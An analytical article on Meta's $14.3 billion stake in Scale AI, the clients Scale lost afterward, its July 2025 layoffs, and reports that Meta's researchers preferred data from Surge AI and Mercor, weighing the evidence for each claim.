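# Meta's reported move away from Scale AI data after buying 49% of the company

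## What Scale AI sold and what Meta bought in June 2025

Scale AI is an American company that sells AI training data that people write, label, rank or check. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who went on to lead Meta's new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google, one of Scale's best-known clients, soon planned to leave, and OpenAI continued a withdrawal it had reportedly begun months before the deal. In August TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new division preferred data from two of Scale's rivals, Surge AI and Mercor, which raised the question of whether Meta was moving away from Scale as a supplier. The answer depends partly on what Meta had paid for, which included more than data.

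### How a data vendor works

AI labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable general-purpose models, buy much of their human-made data from data vendors, which recruit and manage the people who produce it. Palazzolo wrote in *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid startups like Scale billions of dollars for such data in recent years.

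A job starts when a team at the lab writes a specification covering the kind of task, the format, the difficulty, what counts as a good answer, how many examples it needs and by when. The vendor then recruits people and screens them, typically by checking their credentials and setting them a trial task. Scale recruited through two subsidiary platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, according to *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (Jaiswal, Hu and Cai, 2025). Some recruits write ideal answers to questions. Others rank two or more outputs from the lab's model, or write criteria that someone else could use to grade an output. Reviewers check the work and send back anything wrong or careless, and the vendor then delivers the batch.

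The lab uses each type of data it ordered differently. It can train its model to imitate the written answers. It uses rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it trains a second model to predict which output people would prefer, then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well on that prediction. Albergotti (2025), in *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*, traces this line of work to OpenAI, which wanted people to grade a language model's outputs rather than label data. With written criteria, an automated grader can score thousands of new answers, and the lab uses those scores to train the model. The lab can also keep any of this material out of training and use it to test the model.

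A lab might order mechanics problems, for example. A physicist writes one about finding the minimum coefficient of static friction μ that lets a solid cylinder roll down a 30-degree ramp without slipping. Friction f supplies the torque, so f·r = ½mr²·α. Rolling without slipping means a = αr, so f = ½ma. Along the ramp, mg sin θ − f = ma, so f = ⅓mg sin θ. Friction cannot exceed μmg cos θ, so μ must be at least ⅓ tan θ, or about 0.19. The physicist adds a marking scheme with one point each for the torque equation, the rolling condition, treating μmg cos θ as the maximum friction rather than its actual value, and the final number.

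Then the physicist tries the problem on the client's model. If the model gets it right every time, the problem is of little use and the physicist makes it harder. This one would be far too easy for a good model in 2025. If the model keeps losing the third point, the lab can use the problem. A second physicist checks the algebra before the vendor sends it off.

By this stage the vendor knows a good deal about its client. The physicist has been typing into a model that the lab may not have released, and the vendor can see that it confuses a limit with a value. The vendor also knows from the specification that the lab wants mechanics, how much it wants and how urgently. From a few hundred such orders, the vendor can tell fairly well where the client is weak and what it plans to fix. Scale's customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with it, according to a Reuters report carried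 by the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana. Five people told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and road map to a rival.

It is uncertain how much of the industry Scale could see in this way. Vahan Petrosyan, who runs the competing vendor SuperAnnotate, guessed in CNBC's *A frustrated Zuckerberg makes his biggest AI bet* (2025) that Scale had covered "probably 70% of all the models that are built." He offered no count to support this, but Scale's client list was long.

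### From crowd labeling to expert data

Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, when Wang was 19 and still in college. Its early workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). General Motors and Toyota were customers. O'Brien compares the service to a more tailored version of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

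Almost anyone can find the dog in a photo, so crowd-labeling companies compete on price, volume and error rates. They can check labels cheaply by giving the same photo to three people and taking the majority answer. This method fails once the model is better at the task than the labelers. People who cannot solve a problem cannot tell which of two confidently worded solutions is correct, and a majority vote among them only makes a wrong label look reliable. As models improved, the examples still useful for training them came from areas where fewer people could judge the answers, so labs began paying for expert data, which is made by people with professional or advanced academic knowledge.

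Scale also moved toward specialized work. By mid-2025 it was paying "everyone from university professors to coders to comedians," in Albergotti's words, and the work was getting more expensive as labs asked for more specialized material. But a large general workforce is less of an advantage when a client wants a small group of experts in one field, such as organic chemistry. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* still called Scale the juggernaut of the sector, but noted growing competition as labs pushed their models into narrower fields. It named as competitors Surge AI, Mercor (a recruiting startup that investors had valued at $2 billion early in the year) and Handshake, which finds degree-holders through its own network and trains them for the work.

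Scale was growing fast when Meta approached it. It had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues (2025), in *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion*. Scale made that forecast before the deal, when Google and OpenAI were still customers.

### The terms

Scale announced Meta's investment on June 12, 2025. According to a spokesperson in CNBC's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta* (2025), Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake with no voting power. Scale put its own value at more than $29 billion, which is consistent with those terms ($14.3 billion / 0.49 = $29.2 billion). That is about twice the $13.8 billion at which investors valued the company a year earlier, and roughly 34 times its 2024 revenue.

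Much of the cash went to Scale's owners. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, wrote that the company would distribute the proceeds to shareholders and holders of vested equity, who would also remain owners. TechCrunch's *New details emerge on Meta's $14.3B deal for Scale* confirmed that they received dividends rather than selling their shares to Meta. The investment firm Accel alone stood to collect a reported $2.5 billion. Accounts differ on whether Scale kept any of the money. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Scale was paying out only some of it and also using the investment to fund growth.

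Wang left for Meta with a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, with limits on the information he could see, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025). The Scale spokesperson told CNBC that Meta would have no access to Scale's business information or data. Labs that competed with Meta had no obvious way to check this promise, and Wang, who now led Meta's new AI effort, was still a director of the company that handled their prototypes.

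Published figures for the price vary. The Information reported $14.8 billion before the parties had finalized the deal, citing two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters was still using that figure on June 15. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded the price to "around $15 billion," also citing unnamed sources. Wilson Sonsini gave $14.35 billion, which is close to the spokesperson's figure.

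The best single figure for the price remains $14.3 billion, but Meta later reported two other figures that are easy to misread. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, cited $15.1 billion in non-marketable equity investments (stakes in private companies), but that total covers Scale "along with other investment activities." In its quarterly filing, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of the total consideration for Scale as an equity investment and did not explain in that note where the rest went.

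### Why Meta wanted it

Meta's AI program was in trouble. In April 2025 the company released two smaller versions of Llama 4, the latest in its family of openly available language models, and developers were unimpressed. It also previewed a much larger version, Behemoth, which it called "one of the smartest LLMs in the world." After the launch of the smaller models, Meta split its generative AI group in two. Behemoth was still unreleased in June because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that it could match competing models, according to people who spoke to CNBC.

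The same people said Zuckerberg had concluded that an outsider might do better than any current employee, which was unusual for him. Wang had built a large business and knew how the leading labs worked, but he was not a researcher. Jaiswal and colleagues described the hire as a bet on an adept business leader like OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) also presented Wang as what Meta was buying, and put his own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. Petrosyan thought Meta was buying what Scale's people had learned from serving other customers: "When Meta is buying them, they're buying their intelligence."

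These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and, in Petrosyan's case, on a competitor, but they are consistent with one another and with what Meta did next. If they are right, Meta could have got much of what it wanted from the deal without ordering more data from Scale.

Multiple people told CNBC that Meta did not want to upset regulators further by acquiring Scale outright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, had sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial had ended on May 27, 2025, and Meta was waiting for the ruling. Reuters explained that a non-voting minority stake does not require a US merger review, though the agencies can still investigate one if they think the parties designed it to avoid review or that it harms competition. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) pointed to Sections 7 and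 8 of the Clayton Act, which cover mergers and people who sit on the boards of competing companies.

One precedent was Microsoft's $650 million deal to hire most of the startup Inflection AI. The FTC had opened an inquiry into that deal but had taken no enforcement action more than a year later. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that the minority non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection." But the stake also limited Meta's control. Meta told investors in its quarterly filing that it did not have "significant influence over Scale AI's operations," so it could not simply direct Scale to become the supplier its researchers wanted. It could still influence Scale through its orders, as any large customer could.

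### What Meta promised to order

Scale said in its announcement that the agreement would "substantially expand Scale and Meta's commercial relationship." A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models." Later reports about Meta's use of other vendors look striking mainly because of these two statements. Neither statement gives an amount or a time period, or says that Meta would stop buying from other vendors.

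The claim that Meta had paid in advance for data work goes back to Albergotti, who cited two people familiar with the matter. Albergotti reported on June 10 that "a big chunk" of the investment required Scale to provide work for Meta, and that the money was partly an advance on data collection fees. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*, also written before the announcement, said Meta had agreed to "dramatically increase its spending with Scale." An unnamed source in IBJ's *Meta takes $15B stake in Scale AI in bid to catch competitors* expected Meta to expand its use of Scale's labeling services. None of the three reports gave an annual figure for this spending.

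There is some reason for caution about the prepayment. Albergotti's article appeared two days before the announcement and said that Wang would stay on as Scale's chief executive, so either his sources were wrong about that or the terms were still changing. Meta's accounts are also hard to reconcile with a big prepayment. If $13.79 billion of the $14.3 billion price was equity, about $0.5 billion is left for everything else. That would be a very large data order, more than half of Scale's 2024 revenue, but it is under 4% of the price and could have covered other things, such as pay for the people who moved. Meta may instead have committed to future orders on top of the purchase price, which is closer to Platformer's description and would not appear in the equity figure.

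The contract is not public. Both companies said on the record that the deal included more business for Scale, but information about how much Meta would spend, and whether it had to, comes only from the unnamed sources.

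## Summer 2025: Scale AI loses other clients and cuts its data business

Scale was about to lose orders from Meta's competitors, and any extra orders from Meta would first have to replace those. Reuters reported on June 13, 2025, the day after Scale announced the deal, that Google planned to leave. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving too. In mid-July, Scale cut about 14% of its staff.

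### Google

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company (Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). Sources said Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, and one said it had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. In the week of the Meta deal, Google talked to several of Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Two sources said the switch could be quick because of how data-labeling contracts are structured, though Reuters did not describe the terms.

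Google declined to comment. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Google also declined to comment to TIME but pointed the magazine to the Reuters report. Google would be unlikely to do that if it thought the report was wrong. Still, the referral is not a statement from Google, and it leaves open how much work Google moved and when.

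Google was a big customer to lose, but Scale survived. Google's $150 million was about 17% of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. Its planned $200 million was only 10% of the $2 billion Scale expected for 2025, but that forecast required revenue from other customers to grow two and a half times, from $720 million to $1.8 billion. Scale later told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, about $1 billion short of the forecast. Losing Google's entire planned order would explain only a fifth of that shortfall.

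Three of the sources said Google had been trying for more than a year to spread its orders among more vendors. Google had still planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, so adding vendors did not necessarily mean it was leaving Scale. According to the sources, Meta's deal led Google to try to move all its key contracts.

### Microsoft and xAI

There is much less evidence about Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Reuters report on Ada Derana lists Microsoft among the customers "backing away," but gives no amount, date or number of sources. Microsoft declined to comment. Only one source said that xAI was looking to exit, and xAI did not respond. Three days later, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, repeated that both companies were "reportedly" looking to pull back, but added no sources. Both plausibly wanted to leave, since they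 compete with Meta in AI, but neither report establishes that either had stopped ordering.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had apparently begun to withdraw before Meta's deal. When the deal was announced, Forbes reported that OpenAI had started cutting back its work with Scale months earlier and was reviewing other vendors, according to *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab* (Ticong, 2025). Scale denied that OpenAI's spending had changed. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had decided to pull back several months before the deal, and that it spent far less with Scale than Google did.

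OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then seemed to contradict these reports. At a conference in Paris just after the deal, she said OpenAI would keep working with Scale as one of many vendors. "We don't just buy from Scale," she said, according to Nolan, and she warned that innovation would slow if companies stopped working with each other after every acquisition.

On June 18 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal*, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing Scale out. The spokesperson explained that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, that the wind-down was under way before Meta bought its stake, and that OpenAI had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025).

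The timing fits OpenAI's move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to agents, which carry out tasks with little user input. Labs training reasoning models wanted expert data that spelled out each step of a solution, and a single example could cost up to $100, according to Reuters. Scale offered expert data, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI increasingly used newer vendors such as Mercor.

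Friar's remarks are compatible with the spokesperson's account if OpenAI was still buying a little from Scale in June and had not planned to announce that it was stopping. Alternatively, the deal may have turned a gradual reduction into a full exit. The spokesperson explained why OpenAI had cut back, but Meta's stake could still be the reason it stopped completely. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reported that OpenAI denied its decision had anything to do with Meta gaining access to its trade secrets.

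The claim that OpenAI's exit began earlier does not depend on OpenAI's word alone, because Forbes and Reuters had both reported it before the spokesperson confirmed it. This matters because OpenAI may have preferred to present its exit as a judgment about data rather than a reaction to a rival. The main evidence against the claim is Scale's denial, but Scale had a strong reason to reassure its remaining clients.

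### Fear of Meta and the need for better data

These departures had at least two separate causes, which have different implications for Meta's own use of Scale. News coverage often treated the departures as one reaction to Meta's deal.

One reason clients left was the fear that Meta would learn its rivals' plans. Even a partial leak could matter because, according to industry insiders cited by Perrigo, labs tend to arrive at the same training methods eventually, so a lab that keeps its methods secret for longer also keeps its lead for longer. Ryan Kolln, who runs the competing vendor Appen, told TIME that Meta's large stake would make its access to information "a lot more challenging to manage." This fear could only start with the deal and affected only Meta's competitors, so Reuters' sources expected Scale's carmaker and US government clients to stay. Google seems to have left mainly for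 this reason.

The other cause was that some clients needed data that Scale could not supply well enough. If OpenAI's account is right, this problem began at least six months before Meta bought its stake, and better protection of secrets would not have fixed it. Unlike the fear of exposing plans to Meta, it could also affect Meta itself. When reports of doubts inside Meta about Scale's data appeared in August, they resembled OpenAI's complaint much more than Google's. OpenAI's departure is therefore more informative about Meta than Google's, although Google spent far more with Scale.

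### What Scale's assurances covered

Scale tried to calm its clients within days. In an open letter, Droege, the interim chief executive, called Scale "unequivocally, an independent company" and told customers it was not slowing down. In a statement to TIME, which disclosed that it had a technology partnership with Scale, a Scale spokesperson blamed much of the confusion on "smaller competitors who seek to gain from promoting false claims."

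Scale gave its most detailed reply on June 18, the day OpenAI confirmed its exit. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lauren Lennon, who was Scale's general counsel, and Levinson (2025) renewed the promise to keep clients' data from Meta and added that Meta, as a customer, would face the same restrictions as everyone else. As a director, Wang would take no part in daily management, including work for customers, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, meaning that a director with a conflict stays out of the matter. On July 1 Droege repeated the point about Meta in an interview in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025): "There's no preferential access that they have to anything."

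These promises address some risks better than others. Meta's shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to choose Scale's directors or force a decision on the company's managers. If Scale keeps its word, no one at Meta can log in and open data made for Google, and Wang leaves the room when the board discusses Google's contract.

Wang and the employees who followed him to Meta had already learned a great deal about what Scale's clients were buying. Even if they kept every document confidential, they could still remember, when deciding what Meta should train on next, that a competitor had been ordering thousands of mechanics problems. A client would find this almost impossible to detect, and a client that left Scale could protect only its future plans. Scale also applied its own recusal rules, and its managers had reason to please Meta because it was such a large customer.

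Lennon and Levinson also pointed to outside security tests and to certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors award these after checking a company's security controls, so they offer some protection against careless handling of files but almost none against a former chief executive sharing what they remember. Scale's record on files was also poor. Jackson reported that in June Scale had left private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI accessible to outsiders in unsecured Google Docs, some of which anyone with access could edit. This was unrelated to Meta's stake, but it gave clients a third reason to doubt Scale and is hard to reconcile with the assurance that customer data "stays safe and separate."

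### What competing vendors said they gained

Scale's competitors gave reporters impressive figures, but they stood to benefit if AI labs believed that everyone was switching. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said that demand had "tripled overnight." Handshake had only just announced its data business, in an exclusive with Newcomer, so demand may have tripled from a low base. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, told TIME that his company had added $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks, which is not yet revenue. On the day that TIME published this, *Turing Is Switzerland* (Siddharth, 2025) advertised Turing as a neutral supplier to all the leading labs.

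Manu Sharma, who runs Labelbox, told Reuters that clients leaving Scale would probably bring his company "hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of the year. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, and if it spent evenly through the year, about $110 million remained in mid-June. To earn as much as Sharma predicted, Labelbox would have needed all of that and a good deal more from other clients, while Handshake, Turing and Mercor competed for the same work.

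Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a "huge influx of demand" from clients leaving Scale. Bloomberg's report that OpenAI was relying more on Mercor lends this some support, unless its unnamed source came from Mercor. Foody also told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire data labelers themselves, so some of Scale's lost work may not have gone to another vendor.

Lord estimated that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human-made data. If that was roughly true of Google, its planned order from Scale was only about a fifth of its spending, and other suppliers or its own staff already provided the rest. That would have made it easier for Google to leave quickly. None of these vendors published figures that would show how much of Scale's work it had won.

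### The July cuts

On July 16 Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its workforce, and said it would stop working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. A Scale spokesperson gave these figures in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). The layoff figures imply a workforce of about 1,430, close to the roughly 1,500 that Axios reported in June. Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees* gives a total of 900 employees, taken from Scale's website, which would make the cut 22%.

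The layoffs were in the data business. Droege reduced its 16 teams, which Scale called pods, to five covering code, languages, experts, experimental work and audio, according to HR Grapevine (2025). He also merged the sales side into a single "demand generation" team with four pods, each responsible for its own set of customers. Meanwhile, Scale planned to hire more people to serve businesses and governments, for which it builds AI applications.

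Droege told employees in a memo that Scale had expanded its generative AI capacity "too quickly over the past year" and had created "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy," as quoted in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025). The longer extract in Tom's Hardware adds that "shifts in market demand" had also forced Scale to change its plans. Reports that left this out made the cuts look like a correction of old hiring mistakes. Goldman's *I've spent the week at one of the world's top AI research* (2025) quotes a more direct line from the memo, in which Droege wanted to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us."

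Overexpansion and lost clients are hard to separate as causes of the cuts. A company that expects its revenue to more than double will hire before the orders arrive, and it will have too many people if they don't. Scale might have needed to cut some management layers even if Google had stayed. But Droege acknowledged in his memo that some customers had slowed down, only a month after he had assured customers that Scale was not doing so.

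In September, Droege said Scale had "grown every single month since the deal happened," according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). He was counting from June, when clients were already leaving, and describing the whole company, including its government and business work, so his claim does not show that the data business had recovered. Of the large AI clients in these reports, only Meta had publicly promised to buy more data from Scale.

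## August 2025: the report that Meta's researchers preferred Surge AI and Mercor

On August 29, 2025, TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta were using data from Scale's competitors and thought it was better than Scale's. The researchers worked in TBD Lab, the small group inside Meta Superintelligence Labs that builds Meta's leading models. TechCrunch also reported that Ruben Mayer, a Scale executive who had followed Wang to Meta, had left after two months. Some of these claims have much better support than others, but other outlets tended to repeat them together as one story about a deal going wrong.

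### The claims and the replies

The claim that Meta was buying from other vendors is fairly well supported. TechCrunch, citing unnamed people, named Surge AI and Mercor among the vendors. In November, Business Insider reported that Mercor had just ended a large project for Meta, code-named Musen, and cited an email to the contractors. Ngo (2025) relayed that report in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* and put the number of workers in the thousands. So Meta was a big customer of Mercor's within a few months of the TechCrunch report. The project is not evidence of which group at Meta ordered the work or of whether Meta bought from Surge.

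The claim that TBD Lab's researchers rated Scale's data lower has much less evidence behind it. It also came from unnamed people, and later retellings added no new sources. Meta could settle the matter by ordering the same task from all three vendors, training copies of one model on the different batches and comparing the results, but it has not published any such test. Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* quotes Scale's response to the outlet, "Our data quality metrics are at record highs." Scale calculates those metrics itself, and its data could have improved and still been worse than Surge's.

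Mayer, previously Scale's senior vice president for generative AI product and operations, confirmed that he had left. According to TBPN Digest's *Cracks form in Meta's Scale AI partnership as executive exits raise questions* (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, he later told TechCrunch that he had been part of TBD Lab from his first day and had left for personal reasons, not because he was unhappy in the job. Departing executives often cite personal reasons, but there is no evidence against his account here.

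Wang took only about ten Scale employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), so Meta would have noticed the loss of one. One departure is still poor evidence about Scale's data. If anything, Mayer's correction makes the quality claim a little more interesting, because it means that someone who had helped run Scale's AI data business was in the group that reportedly disliked its data.

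### Surge AI

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 with his savings, after seeing data-labeling failures at Facebook. Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale, with about 110 employees and no outside investors, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B revenue* (2025). That count excludes the contractors who make its data, whom Surge recruits through a platform called DataAnnotation, much as Scale does through Outlier.

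Surge mainly sells human feedback on model outputs and experts' judgments of which output is better, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Sacra's *Surge gains from independence and quality* attributes Surge's advantage to independent ownership and close management of the work through expert workflows, trust ratings for contributors, and systems for sending work back to be redone. Scale had a broader range of products, including software for managing data and testing models, but that range is of limited use to a lab that has its own software and mainly wants reliable answers from subject experts.

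Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates. For Surge to be cheaper per usable example, the proportion of its examples that were usable would have to be more than two to five times Scale's, depending on the rate. Few vendors can be that much better than a competitor that is still in business, so clients must also have been paying for something else, most likely to avoid finding the bad examples themselves. A wrong answer that gets into training can also do damage that costs far more than the example did.

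### Mercor

Brendan Foody and two school friends, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, started Mercor in 2023 as a highly automated staffing agency. It used language models to read résumés and interview software engineers overseas for American startups. According to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers in early 2024, so Mercor was supplying people to Scale before the two companies competed for the same clients.

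Mercor still automates its screening. Contrary Research describes a structured 20-minute video interview and reports that Mercor had assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a feature on people who train AI to do their old jobs, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

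Katya then joined several hundred people in a Slack channel. They were writing sample questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and grading criteria, and a single task took hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client." Two days after Katya started, Mercor paused the project, then soon canceled it.

Mercor recruits for each order, so it can assemble a group of tax lawyers without keeping them busy all year. This also leaves much of the risk with workers like Katya. Scale had to find the right people within a very large standing pool of contractors. On paper, that pool contained plenty of qualified people. In TBPN Digest's *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025), Droege says that roughly 15% of Scale's hundreds of thousands of contributors have doctorates. Even if there were only 200,000 contributors, 30,000 of them would have doctorates. By Mercor's own count, that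 is as many as the professionals of all kinds who were working through it each week in 2026. If Scale's expert data was weak, the more likely reasons are that Scale gave tasks to the wrong people or that some of the degrees were fake.

Mercor was smaller than its two rivals in 2025. 茄子, relaying The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. Investors nonetheless valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, five times its valuation early that year.

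Foody argued that Mercor's data was better because Mercor paid workers more. He put its average pay at $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge. The companies' job pages show a similar gap between Mercor and Scale, with $90 to $110 an hour for science and engineering experts at Mercor and $30 to $50 at Scale. But if Foody is right about Surge, higher pay can't be the whole explanation, because Surge paid workers about the same as Scale while charging clients far more, and TBD Lab's researchers still reportedly preferred its data.

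Musen also fits poorly with Foody's argument. Ngo reports that it paid $21 an hour, less than half the roughly $45 that Mercor's website listed for generalists and well within Scale's range for the same kind of work. At least one of Meta's large orders from Mercor was therefore for fairly ordinary labor. The shift to expert data explains why a lab would hire Mercor to find physicists, but not why Meta hired Mercor for work at this pay rate when it owned 49% of a company that specialized in such work. Meta may have wanted extra capacity or a second opinion on Scale's labels, or the team that placed the order may have liked working with Mercor.

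Scale sued Mercor within days of the TechCrunch report. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes the allegation that an employee named Ling took more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, including strategies for a large customer. According to the complaint, Mercor's lawyer conceded that the documents were still on Ling's personal Google Drive and that Ling was working on that customer's account. The customer is unnamed, so the case does not establish that the two companies were competing for Meta's business. Any claims either company made about the other's quality that autumn came from a party to the lawsuit.

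### Evidence on Scale's data from outside Meta

In June 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts," a program in which Scale was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. Citing Inc., Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager of the review queue told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for. The manager also recalled Scale's staff assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Supervisors resorted to ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-written text, and memos called for excluding contributors from whole countries.

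Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." Scale's answer matters because clients train on the delivered data, which can be much cleaner than what contributors submit. If a fifth of submissions were spam and reviewers passed all the honest work, catching 90% of the spam would leave about 2.4% spam in the delivered data. Catching half would leave about 11%, a serious problem for a client paying for experts. Scale did not give a catch rate. The former queue manager thought there were too few people to track down the spammers, and former contractors said many spammers were paid.

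The worst interpretation is somewhat less likely because Google received the data from this program and, until Meta's deal, still planned to spend more with Scale. The program had also ended more than a year before Meta invested, which gave Scale enough time to fix its vetting.

Cheating remained a problem, though. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* draws on internal documents showing that Scale had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. It also found supposedly verified accounts for sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found similar offers of European accounts, one illustrated with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Such sales can defeat even a careful credential check, because the vendor checked the credentials of the person who opened the account, not those of the buyer. Any vendor with remote workers, including Surge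 and Mercor, faces this risk.

Scale left client files open online in June, and some of them listed contractors as "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating," according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Scale was evidently looking for bad work and finding it. The files also included audio clips that Scale's workers had labeled for Meta to train a chatbot's speech, so some people at Meta had used Scale's data directly by the time of the TechCrunch report.

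An Africa Uncensored investigation often mentioned in this connection is weak evidence about Scale, because its subject is Mindrift, a platform belonging to the data vendor Toloka. Arends and Cleary spent a year on the investigation, which appeared in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) three days before TechCrunch's report. They collected more than 5,770 of Mindrift's job postings, found only 238 distinct titles among them, and spoke to workers who had waited weeks or months for a task. They argue that vendors try to impress clients and investors by recruiting far more people than they need.

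Arends and Cleary mention Scale only briefly, because its Outlier platform had more than 42,000 jobs advertised on LinkedIn on one day in May. Surge's DataAnnotation had more than 5,000 on a day in July, so bulk advertising does not distinguish Scale from Surge, which Meta's researchers reportedly preferred. Arends and Cleary did not test any vendor's data.

casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* nevertheless applies these findings to Scale. The site is that of Antonio Casilli, a professor in Paris whom Arends and Cleary quote. The post combines their investigation with the leaked documents and TechCrunch's report, and concludes that Scale defrauded Meta of $15 billion in something like a Ponzi scheme. In this version, some researchers' preference has become a discovery by Meta that Scale had broken its promises. None of the three reports supports that.

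Scale may also have found it harder to keep good contractors after the deal. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former contractors described pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and less work, and some workers were leaving. Skilled workers tend to leave first because they usually have the most alternatives. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported that Outlier had recruited experts in medicine, physics and economics, while its workers described combing Instagram accounts and transcribing pornographic soundtracks. Both accounts are consistent with Scale being poor at matching people to work, though five contractors are a very small sample and Down's report appeared well after August 2025.

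All this makes the researchers' reported opinion plausible but does not confirm it. The closest thing to an on-the-record assessment of Scale by a client is OpenAI's statement in June that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

### Was Meta retreating from Scale?

Meta would be retreating from Scale as a supplier only if its orders were falling or moving to other vendors, but no published figure shows how it divided its spending among Scale, Surge, Mercor and others in August 2025 or later. The available financial evidence suggests that Meta was not retreating. Both companies had promised a larger commercial relationship, and Albergotti's sources described part of the investment as an advance payment for data. Simplify's *Scale AI*, a profile on a jobs site, cites a Forbes estimate that Meta's yearly purchase pledge through 2030 equals nearly half of Scale's sales. Scale's 2025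 revenue was just under $1 billion, so the pledge would be somewhat less than $500 million a year. If the estimate is right, Meta had committed to buying from Scale for years, whatever its researchers thought of the product.

Using several vendors is also normal. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes research by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies. SOMO counted 18 data suppliers for Amazon, and says large technology companies keep multiple contracts so that they can compare offers and avoid depending on one vendor. On this view, Meta's use of Surge and Mercor is unsurprising.

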